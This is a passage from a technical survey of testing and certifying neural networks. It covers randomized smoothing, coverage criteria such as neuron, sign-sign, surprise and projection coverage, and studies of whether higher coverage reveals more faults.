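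Splitting can also miss failures. If the network is confidently wrong in a small region surrounded by inputs with large margins, the early stages will discard everything nearby. Webb and colleagues used a splitting method to measure how often random noise changes a network's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against that method because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee that holds with high probability.

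### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues change the classifier so that random samples can certify its local robustness. Given a network $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ runs $f$ on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value, and returns the label that $f$ gives most often.

Suppose $f$ returns the most common label with probability at least $p_A$ under this noise, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every input within straight-line distance

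$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability $p$. Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$, the safest assumption, reduces this to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof works because moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d$, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst $f$ separates the labels with a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. For that $f$, the probability of the original label falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d < R$. The proof holds for networks of any structure or size.

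Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. It guesses the most common label from 100 noisy copies, counts how often $f$ returns that label on 100,000 new copies, and computes a lower limit on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. If all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$. This is the earlier bound for tests without a failure, with 6.9 in place of 3 because the confidence is higher. The limit gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify. Doubling the radius would take hundreds of trillions of samples.

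More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best $\sigma$ for each radius:

| Radius | Correct without a robustness requirement | Correct and certified at this radius | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

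A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps each. The percentages are estimates from a sample, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

A certificate consists of a label and a radius within which $g$ is meant to keep returning that label. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance, over the random noise it draws, of returning a radius within which $g$ changes its answer. Across 10,000 images, up to about 10 such errors would be expected. The certificate doesn't establish that the label is correct. At 110 seconds per image, certifying all 10,000 would take one graphics processor nearly 13 days.

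The guarantee also applies to $g$, not to the original network, so the installed system has to add noise and take a vote for every input. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images to keep the risk of returning a label other than $g$'s below 0.1%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can raise the abstention rate with a change smaller than the certified radius, by moving the input to where the vote is almost tied. An aircraft or car that relied on such a classifier would need a safe way to continue when the classifier abstains.

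## How does coverage-guided testing choose its tests?

Random samples follow the operational profile, so most exercise a network in much the same way. In coverage-guided testing, the tester lists behaviours that a test suite should exercise and creates inputs for those that no test has reached. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the approach. The papers propose dozens of coverage criteria, which differ mainly in what counts as a new behaviour.

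### The score and the loop

Most of the criteria fit one formula, which *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* states in general form. If $R$ is the set of objectives and $T$ is the test suite, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of objectives in } R \text{ that } T \text{ meets}}{\text{number of objectives in } R}$$

The tester raises the score by repeating four steps:

1. Choose an objective that no test has met.
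2. Generate an input that meets it, usually by altering an existing input.
3. Run the network on the new input and judge the output with an oracle.
4. Add the input to the suite, update the score, and stop at a target score or when time runs out.

DO-178C uses coverage only to check tests written from requirements. Here the criterion supplies the tests as well as the score.

It is quick to check whether a test suite meets an objective, but determining whether any input could meet it is NP-complete. A tester who has not reached 100% coverage therefore often cannot tell whether the remaining objectives are impossible to meet or only difficult.

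### Criteria for single neurons

The small two-input network from earlier can illustrate several criteria. Call the neurons in its first hidden layer A1, A2 and A3, and those in its second B1, B2 and B3. For four inputs, their sums before the ReLU are:

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
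| (0.5, 0.6) | 2.6 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.3 | −1.7 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 2.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 | −2.4 |

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the first of these criteria. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $v_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses, then

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : v_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

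With $t = 0$, the input (0, 1) activates four of the six neurons and scores 67%. Adding (0.5, 0.4) also activates B2 and raises the score to 83%. No test suite can score higher, because A2's sum is $-2x_2$, which is never positive when the inputs lie between 0 and 1.

Neuron coverage treats two inputs as different if they activate different neurons. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, and images of different digits shared 46. The coverage score depends heavily on $t$, the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. With $t = 0.75$, ten random inputs ran every line of code in each of 15 networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons, and under 2% in three large image classifiers.

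The criterion ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so A1 counts as equally active at 0.9 and 2.6. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, makes finer distinctions. For each neuron, the tester records the lowest and highest outputs on the training data, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$, and divides the range between them into $k$ equal sections. Multisection coverage is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

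$$\text{multisection coverage} = \frac{\sum_{n} (\text{sections of neuron } n \text{ that some test reaches})}{k\,|N|}$$

Boundary coverage looks outside the range:

$$\text{boundary coverage} = \frac{|\{n : v_n(x) < \text{low}_n \text{ or } v_n(x) > \text{high}_n \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Suppose A1's output on the training data ran from 0.5 to 4.5, and the tester splits that range into four sections. The four inputs in the table reach every section except the one from 3.5 to 4.5. The input (1, 1) gives 5, which is above the range, so it counts towards boundary coverage. Tests with a high multisection score resemble the full variety of the training data, while those with a high boundary score push the network into states it did not reach on that data.

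### A network version of MC/DC

All of these criteria apply to neurons one at a time. MC/DC requires evidence that each condition in a program can change its decision. Sun and colleagues adapted it to cover the effect of one neuron on another, treating a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision.

Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of such a pair if the earlier neuron is the only one in its layer that switches between active and inactive, and the later neuron switches too. The score is the fraction of all pairs covered. In the small network, the inputs (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4) cover the pair A3 and B3 because only A3 switches in the first hidden layer and B3 goes from 2.7 to −2.4.

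That is one of the nine pairs between the hidden layers. Leaving aside sums of exactly zero, A1 and B1 are always active on this input range and A2 is always inactive. None of these three can switch, so no test can cover the seven pairs that include at least one of them. The other two pairs are A3 with B2 and A3 with B3.

A later neuron can also change a lot without switching, or switch when no earlier neuron does, so Sun and colleagues added three variants. The table compares each example input with (0.1, 0.5).

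| Criterion | Earlier layer | Later neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the chosen neuron switches | Switches | (0.5, 0.4): B3 goes from 2.7 to −2.4 |
| Sign-value | Only the chosen neuron switches | Changes greatly without switching | (0.5, 0.4): B2 goes from 0.7 to 7.2 |
| Value-sign | Values change but no neuron switches | Switches | (0.5, 0.6): B3 goes from 2.7 to −1.7 |
| Value-value | Values change but no neuron switches | Changes greatly without switching | (0, 1): B3 goes from 2.7 to 8 |

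The tester decides how large a change must be to count. Sun and colleagues required a change by a factor of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage in their experiments, so the last example would not have qualified.

The analogy with MC/DC is loose. In a program, the other conditions stay the same or cannot affect the result, so the chosen condition must have caused the change. The other neurons in a network only have to keep their state, active or inactive, so their values can still change. In the sign-sign example, A1 fell from 2.4 to 0.9 as A3 turned on. The later neuron would not have switched without A3, but in a larger network, small changes in many other neurons could switch it by themselves.

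### Surprise relative to the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) object in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that counting neurons gives little information about any single input. Boundary coverage, for example, records that a neuron left its usual range but not by how far. They instead measure how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses to the training data.

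For a classifier, they list all the neuron outputs for an input and treat the list as a point in space. Let $d_a$ be the distance from a new input's point to the nearest training point with the same predicted label. Let $d_b$ be the distance from that training point to the nearest one with a different label. Then

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{d_a}{d_b}$$

If $d_b = 6$, a new input at distance 3 has a surprise of 0.5, and one at distance 9 has a surprise of 1.5. For tasks without labels, such as choosing a steering angle, Kim and colleagues instead estimate how densely the training points fill the space around the new point, and define surprise as the negative logarithm of that density.

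To turn surprise into a coverage score, the tester sets an upper limit $U$ and divides the range from 0 to $U$ into equal buckets:

$$\text{surprise coverage} = \frac{\text{buckets that contain at least one test's surprise}}{\text{all buckets}}$$

With $U = 2$ and four buckets, the two inputs above fill two buckets and score 50%. The limit $U$ is needed because surprise has no natural maximum. A picture of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for an animal classifier but would be a poor test of it. Each input fills only one bucket, so four inputs can be enough to reach 100%, and many very different inputs can share a bucket.

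Surprise is relevant to robustness. Kim and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise adversarial examples from their surprise values alone. In its best results, the detector separated adversarial examples from ordinary images perfectly for handwritten digits and almost as well for small colour photographs.

### Covering the operating conditions

In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) measure coverage over combinations of operating conditions that a domain expert would recognise, such as rain on a curved road. They leave the network's neurons out of the score, arguing that covering a neuron is unlikely to bring direct benefits when nobody can say what it means.

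Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible, as it did for the collision-avoidance data of Stefani and colleagues. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the data to cover only every combination of values within each group of $k$ conditions. For the same 20 conditions, there are 1,710 such combinations when $k = 2$ and 30,780 when $k = 3$.

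The expert can also give each value a weight, and the product of the weights sets how many images a combination needs. If rain has weight 3 and a curved road has weight 2, the data must include six images of rain on a curved road. Writing $w(c)$ for the number required for combination $c$ and $m(c)$ for the number present,

$$\text{projection coverage} = \frac{\sum_c \min(m(c),\, w(c))}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

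Extra images of a common combination cannot make up for a missing one, because the minimum caps what each combination contributes.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on a system that detects cars ahead. They used six conditions: the weather (three kinds), whether the road is straight or curved, whether it has one or two lanes, which lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. These give 72 possible combinations, excluding those that put the car in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting with five images, their program chose six more scenes, which a driving simulator drew. The 11 images covered all 69 possible pairs of values from different conditions.

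Coverage based on a list of conditions treats two images as the same if their listed conditions match. Pairwise coverage can also miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as an oncoming car on a curve in the rain. However, a certification authority can read the score and dispute the list of conditions, which is much harder with a list of neurons.

### Which criteria are stronger

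Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if a full score on the second guarantees a full score on the first. Neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, because any neuron that switches between two tests must be active in one of them. Sign-sign coverage is in turn weaker than safety coverage, which requires a test for every pattern of active neurons. Neuron, boundary and multisection coverage are all special cases of Sun and colleagues' four proposed criteria, given a suitable definition of a "great change".

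The ranking applies only to full scores, so a suite with 90% sign-sign coverage might have lower neuron coverage than one with 80% sign-sign coverage. If a network has neurons that never switch, like A1 in the example, no suite can reach full sign-sign coverage and the guarantee never applies. Surprise and projection coverage are not in this ranking because they do not count neurons or pairs of neurons. A suite that meets a stronger criterion also does not necessarily find more faults.

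### Generating inputs that meet an objective

Gradient search works because small changes to an input usually have predictable effects on a network. The tester computes how each input value affects a chosen neuron, changes the values slightly in the direction that increases its output, and repeats. DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, tests several networks that do the same job and looks for a disagreement at the same time. It starts from an image that they all give label $c$, picks one network $j$ and an inactive neuron $n$, and increases

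$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 v_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to label $c$. The first two terms push network $j$ away from the label while the others keep it, and the last term activates the neuron. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. DeepXplore also restricts the changes to keep the images realistic, for instance by allowing only brighter or darker versions.

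Fuzzing needs no gradients. Guo and colleagues describe a loop in which a program picks an existing input, called a seed, alters it at random, runs the network on it, and checks the answer. If the new input raised coverage, the program keeps it as a seed. DeepHunter, one of the tools that *RobOT* (2021) reviews, combines random seeds with DeepGauge's criteria in this way. Each attempt takes little compute, but Huang and colleagues point out that fuzzing cannot guarantee that it will meet any particular objective.

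A tester can use linear programming to search for an input that meets a specific objective. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so the tester can fix the desired pattern and use a solver to find the nearest input that produces it. Suppose the suite contains (0.1, 0.5), and the tester wants to cover the pair A3 and B3. The new input must keep A1 active and A2 inactive while turning A3 and B3 off. That requires $x_1$ to exceed $x_2$, and B3's sum is then $-4x_1 - x_2$, which is negative. If the solver requires a difference of at least 0.002, the nearest solution is (0.301, 0.299), which changes each value by 0.201. The solver doesn't have to split cases, which is the step that makes full verification slow. If it finds no solution, no input with that pattern meets the objective, though an input with another pattern might.

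Concolic testing combines concrete runs with this symbolic calculation. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* describes DeepConcolic, a tool that runs the existing tests to find the one closest to meeting an objective, then uses a solver to alter that test until it meets the objective. The same procedure works for many criteria and can start from a single input. However, some layers are hard to express in linear constraints. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) notes that max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, needs special treatment.

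| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Ability to run the network and read what the criterion counts | One run per attempt, often many attempts | The objective may still be possible |
| Gradient search | The weights | About 0.12 seconds per image for one run and gradient on VGG-16, times the number of steps | The objective may still be possible |
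| Linear programming | The weights, and layers that suit linear constraints | 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per call on networks with a few hundred neurons | No input with the chosen pattern meets the objective |
| Concolic testing | The same as linear programming | Runs of the existing tests plus solver calls | The objective may still be possible with another starting test or pattern |

The choice of criterion affects computing time even more. One of the digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested has 182 hidden neurons, in layers of 87, 33 and 62, and ten outputs. Neuron coverage sets 182 objectives for it, while sign-sign coverage sets 5,537, including pairs with the outputs. At one solver call per pair, sign-sign coverage would take nearly an hour on their laptop. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten largest weights into each neuron, which reduces the pairs to 1,050 and the solver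 time to about 11 minutes. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same.

### DeepXplore and disagreement between networks

Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks, using 2,000 starting inputs per network. They also measured how long DeepXplore took to reach full neuron coverage.

| Task | Neurons per network | Disagreements found per network | Seconds to full coverage | Starting inputs for full coverage |
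|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 52–268 | 827–1,968 | 6.6–7.6 | 9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 14,888–94,059 | 1,969–1,996 | 42.7–45.3 | 35 |
| Steering a car | 844–1,560 | 1,720–1,930 | 9.8–12.3 | 12 |
| Malicious PDF files | 402–802 | 789–1,253 | 23.2–31.1 | 6 |
| Malicious Android apps | 102–402 | 2,000 | 152.9–196.4 | 16 |

For the image and driving networks, "full" coverage excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. On average, DeepXplore found a disagreement within one second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left in the original scene but turned right into a guardrail when DeepXplore darkened it slightly.

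Disagreement between the networks serves as the oracle. If two networks give different labels to an image that has only one right label, at least one is wrong, and testers can tell this without labeling the image. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this a pseudo-oracle. It lets testers change an image more than a rule that keeps it close to the original would allow, such as by dimming the whole scene. A person still has to find out which network is wrong, or trust a majority vote.

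The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train networks independently. Their own three driving networks were variants of one design, trained on the same data, so they could share failures as the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment did. The method also has difficulty finding inputs on which nearly identical networks disagree. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

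These results do not show how much neuron coverage contributed, because DeepXplore was also searching directly for disagreements. Pei and colleagues ran the search on images of digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. Including the term raised neuron coverage by only one or two percentage points, and the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The images it found were 7% to 30% further from their starting images. Pei and colleagues take this as greater diversity, and argue that many similar images may expose the same underlying fault. But distance is only a rough sign that images expose different faults, because two images can be far from their starting image and still fail for the same reason.

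### Sun and colleagues' experiments and the nearness oracle

Sun and colleagues used a single network and took their oracle from local robustness, which requires that a new input close to a correctly labelled one get the same label. If the label changed, they counted the pair as an adversarial example and treated it as a fault.

The study trained ten digit classifiers with three to five hidden layers, each at least 97% accurate, and used linear programming to generate tests. The table gives the range across the ten networks.

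| Criterion | Coverage reached | Adversarial examples as a share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

For larger networks they switched to gradient search. On a classifier of small colour images, sign-sign coverage exceeded 90%. Covering every pair of neurons was infeasible for the much larger VGG-16, so they grouped neurons into sets and sampled 2,000 pairs of sets. Depending on the size of the sets, 10.5% to 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial examples.

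Sun and colleagues conclude that their criteria balance the ability to find faults against the computation needed to generate tests. The claim about computation is well supported for the small networks, where nearly every objective was reachable with solver calls of under a second. The evidence for fault-finding is weaker because the solver searched for the smallest change that would meet each objective. This produced close pairs of inputs, which are where adversarial examples occur. The experiment did not include equally close pairs chosen without a coverage criterion, so it cannot separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of searching among nearby inputs.

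The nearness oracle also cannot detect a fault on an input that is far from every labelled one, even if the network's answer is absurd. When Sun and colleagues aimed for boundary values in VGG-16, 22.7% of the tests were adversarial examples, but the images had changed much more than in the sign-sign tests. The more an image changes, the less safely a tester can assume that its correct label has stayed the same.

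### Transformers and language models

Most coverage criteria come from work on image classifiers. Language models use transformers, which split text into pieces called tokens and combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention. To apply coverage criteria to these models, the tester first has to decide what counts as a neuron. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, along with some of the values inside those parts. It leaves out the intermediate quantities that attention uses to compare tokens.

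Many criteria take too much computation to use on large models. The computation for neuron coverage grows in proportion to the number of tests and the number of neurons. According to Ren and colleagues, the computation for sign-sign coverage grows with the square of both numbers, because every test must be compared with every other. Doubling both the tests and the neurons therefore multiplies the computation by 16. For this reason, they left sign-sign coverage out of their study of models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They kept neuron, multisection and boundary coverage, and added two newer approaches.

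NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, looks at how the neurons in a layer vary together. It adds up the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons:

$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} |\text{cov}(v_i, v_j)|$$

A suite scores higher if it makes neurons vary more, or vary together more strongly. The score has no maximum, so a tester can compare two suites on the same network but cannot say that either is 90% complete. Causality-aware coverage instead uses statistical tests to find which connections between neurons have a detectable effect when the suite runs, and reports them as a share of all the network's connections. Ren and colleagues calculated it for only three layers of each model to limit the computation.

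MNCOVER, which Guo and colleagues review, is specific to transformers. It applies multisection coverage to the values that represent each word and to the attention between pairs of words, ignoring words and pairs that matter little to the task. A test can therefore count as new because the attention between two words differs from that in earlier tests, even if the model gives the same answer.

All these criteria require access to the model's internal values, so Ren and colleagues could study only models with public weights. A developer applying for certification has that access, but a company that builds on another firm's model through an online service may not. For that situation, Guo and colleagues describe criteria that use only inputs and outputs. One approach is to train a second network to summarise each input in a few numbers, then check how many combinations of those numbers the tests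 include.

Coverage guidance has so far brought modest gains for language models. In tests by Ren and colleagues, guidance from single-neuron criteria increased the number of adversarial inputs found by less than 5%. They could recognise those inputs because the task was classification, where an altered sentence should keep its label. A model that writes free text can give two differently worded answers that are both correct, so testers can't easily use nearness or disagreement to recognise mistakes.

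## Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

A developer might report that a test suite activated every neuron in a network and the network passed every test. Whether a certification authority should treat this as evidence of safety depends on which of three claims is true, and testing each claim requires a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment needed |
|---|---|
| Coverage guidance helps a search find failures | Run the same search with and without guidance, with the same computing time and the same permitted changes to the inputs, and count the different failures |
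| A higher score predicts a better test suite | Score many suites of equal size on one network, using realistic inputs, and compare the scores with the faults each suite reveals |
| A high score on passed tests means a safer network | Score many networks and compare the scores with a separate measure of how safe each network is |

Early papers supplied little evidence that higher coverage reveals more faults. Pei and colleagues called neuron coverage a good measure of how comprehensive testing is, mainly because it varied between inputs when code coverage did not. *DeepTest* (2017), a paper on testing driving networks, reported that neuron coverage changed with the steering angle, and treated coverage as a sign of variety in the inputs and outputs. Neither result shows that a more varied test suite reveals more faults.

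### Would the search have found the failures anyway?

Coverage-guided tools find many failures, but most of these tools also search directly for adversarial examples. Li and colleagues argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that this search, rather than coverage, probably explains the results. Coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into small regions. The researchers found adversarial examples throughout these regions, but natural inputs were very sparse there.

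If that is right, a tool that searches for adversarial examples will succeed in whichever regions it uses to satisfy a coverage criterion. Suppose half of its attempts succeed. After 1,000 attempts in different regions, it has a high coverage score and about 500 failures. But 1,000 attempts in a single region would also have produced about 500 failures, with hardly any coverage. Sun and colleagues' experiments lacked the comparison that could rule out this explanation, and in Pei and colleagues' experiments the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements found.

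*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided tools with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient towards a wrong answer, keeps every change within a fixed limit, and ignores coverage. The coverage-guided tools also found adversarial examples, but usually by making larger changes that a person could see. Adversarial examples did not necessarily raise coverage. The comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage, because the coverage-guided tools could blur or rotate an image while PGD could only adjust pixel values slightly.

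*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this work and also concluded that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones. However, retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the faults that coverage-driven methods had found, even when Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven methods to changes for which a gradient exists. Coverage-driven methods can therefore find faults that remain after gradient-based retraining, which is a reason to use both.

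### What happens when testers maximise neuron coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised neuron coverage and measured the effect on the tests. They modified PGD and another standard attack by adding a term that rewards more even activity among the neurons in a layer, which pushes inactive neurons to activate. They varied the weight on this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They tested eight networks, which either classified digits, classified small colour photographs or steered a car.

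Harel-Canada and colleagues then checked whether test suites with higher coverage were better in three respects. They measured fault detection by the share of images that the network got wrong. They measured naturalness with two standard scores for computer-generated images, one for how recognisable and varied the images are and one for how far they are from the originals. Third, they measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible labels. Each comparison produced 64 results, and they counted a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

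| Quality of the suite | Strong link in the hoped-for direction | Link in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The correlation between coverage and fault detection varied even within one network. For a digit classifier with ten hidden layers, the correlation under one attack was −0.67 when any output above zero counted as activation, and 0.76 when the threshold was 0.2. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same test suites by changing only the threshold.

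In an experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, a search raised coverage without testing more behaviour. It started with 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, all correctly classified. The search raised coverage by about 40%, to 0.34, but 45% of the network's predictions were now "8". Images of eights activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so the search had altered many of the other images until the network classified them as eights.

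Part of the negative correlation between coverage and failures comes from how Harel-Canada and colleagues built the test suites, so it may not hold for suites of ordinary images. The term they added to increase coverage works against the attack, because a change that activates more neurons may not be the one that best fools the network. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images without the term and on 35% at its highest weight. The results are therefore better evidence against maximising neuron coverage than against measuring it. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against using coverage as the objective, but they don't call it useless.

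Other tools also produce unrealistic inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned many driving scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer. No driver could steer from such an image, so a wrong answer on it is not a fault. Yan and colleagues compare testing with such images to giving a program an input that its instructions forbid.

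### Suites of equal size

The size of a test suite can exaggerate the link between coverage and faults, as it did in the Java programs that Inozemtseva and Holmes studied. A larger test suite for a neural network likewise usually activates more neurons and contains more failing inputs.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, describe a fairer comparison made by Li and colleagues, who assembled sets of natural images that were equal in size but differed in how many images the network misclassified. The existing coverage criteria could not reliably distinguish the sets that revealed more errors from those that revealed fewer. This is close to the experiment needed to test the claim about test suites, because it holds size constant and does not use adversarial examples.

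### Do networks with higher coverage behave better?

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve. ResNet20, a classifier of small colour photographs, reached 100% neuron coverage on its 10,000 test images but labelled only 68.7% of them correctly. Raising the activation threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut its coverage on the same images from 99% to 14%.

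The results of Usman and colleagues give little support for their suggestion that developers could choose between networks for the same task by favouring the one with higher coverage on most criteria. Of their three digit classifiers, the least accurate had the highest sign-sign coverage, at 44% compared with 6% and 11% for the others. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but a larger study also found no useful relationship.

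Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each with three kinds of adversarial examples, which gave 100 networks. They ran the same standard test set through every network for a given task, then compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness. One of these measures was the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that can alter the answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation between a criterion and robustness was also weak, and appeared for just one of the two sets of images. Computing all the measures took 4,150 GPU hours, and the coverage criteria took the most time.

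Differences in network design could hide a relationship in this study. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a sigmoid neuron's output is always above zero, so a single input can give a sigmoid network almost full neuron coverage. A tanh neuron can output negative values, so an equally good tanh network would score much lower. Dong and colleagues compared four families of networks and found that one often showed correlations opposite to those of the others.

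Yan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping the design fixed. At each of ten steps, they added the 250 images that raised coverage most to a network's training data and retrained the network. Coverage rose throughout, but robustness did not rise steadily with it. The correlations between individual coverage criteria and measures of robustness all lay between −0.4 and 0.4. The experiment concerns the coverage of training data, so it is only indirectly relevant to a finished network that has passed its tests.

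In conventional software, tests improve a program because developers fix the faults they reveal. Retraining a neural network is a less dependable fix. Dong and colleagues found no link between how much new examples raised coverage and how much retraining improved robustness, except for one criterion, where the link was negative. They suggest that a retrained network may differ so much from the original that it is effectively a new one. Yan and colleagues retrained networks on examples from either a coverage-guided method or PGD, and found that this protected them against the method used but not against the other.

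All of these studies use robustness to adversarial examples as a substitute for safety. Byun and colleagues object that nobody knows how well this robustness predicts performance when no attacker is present. Mistaking a mule for a donkey is a different kind of failure from mistaking a donkey for a cat because someone altered the picture. Coverage may therefore still be related to failures in ordinary use, but a developer who relies on such a relation would have to provide evidence for it.

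### What a covered neuron represents

Cheng and colleagues object that full structural coverage of a network is either trivial or intractable, depending on its activation function. A tanh neuron has no branch, so one input can cover all the code. If testers count every ReLU as a separate decision, a large network has far too many combinations to cover.

In a conventional program, a condition such as "the aircraft is below 500 feet" comes from a requirement, so exercising it tests something an engineer intended. Developers can only try to work out what an individual neuron means after training, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues base their coverage score on operating conditions. Huang and colleagues present neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, which records whether code ran but not whether it did what it should. Neuron coverage gives even less information, because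 nothing specifies what each neuron should do.

Research on visualising networks supports this objection. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, activating each once would not be enough. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both gives full coverage but does not test a vehicle without a sign, a sign without a vehicle, or an empty road.

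### Criteria based on layers

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), the criterion that adds up the covariances between neurons, was a response to these objections. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the neurons in a layer work together, so a criterion should measure how their outputs vary jointly instead of reducing them to "on" and "off". In tests on nine image and text networks, NLC matched the paper's ranking of test suites by diversity and fault detection better than earlier criteria did. Searches guided by NLC also found many varied, natural-looking errors.

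Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a proper coverage criterion because adding a test can lower the score. For example, if a neuron in the output layer gives 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance of its output is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two tests.

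Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with outputs 5 and −5 run first, and 100 if those with 10 and −10 do. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the other layers have little effect on the score.

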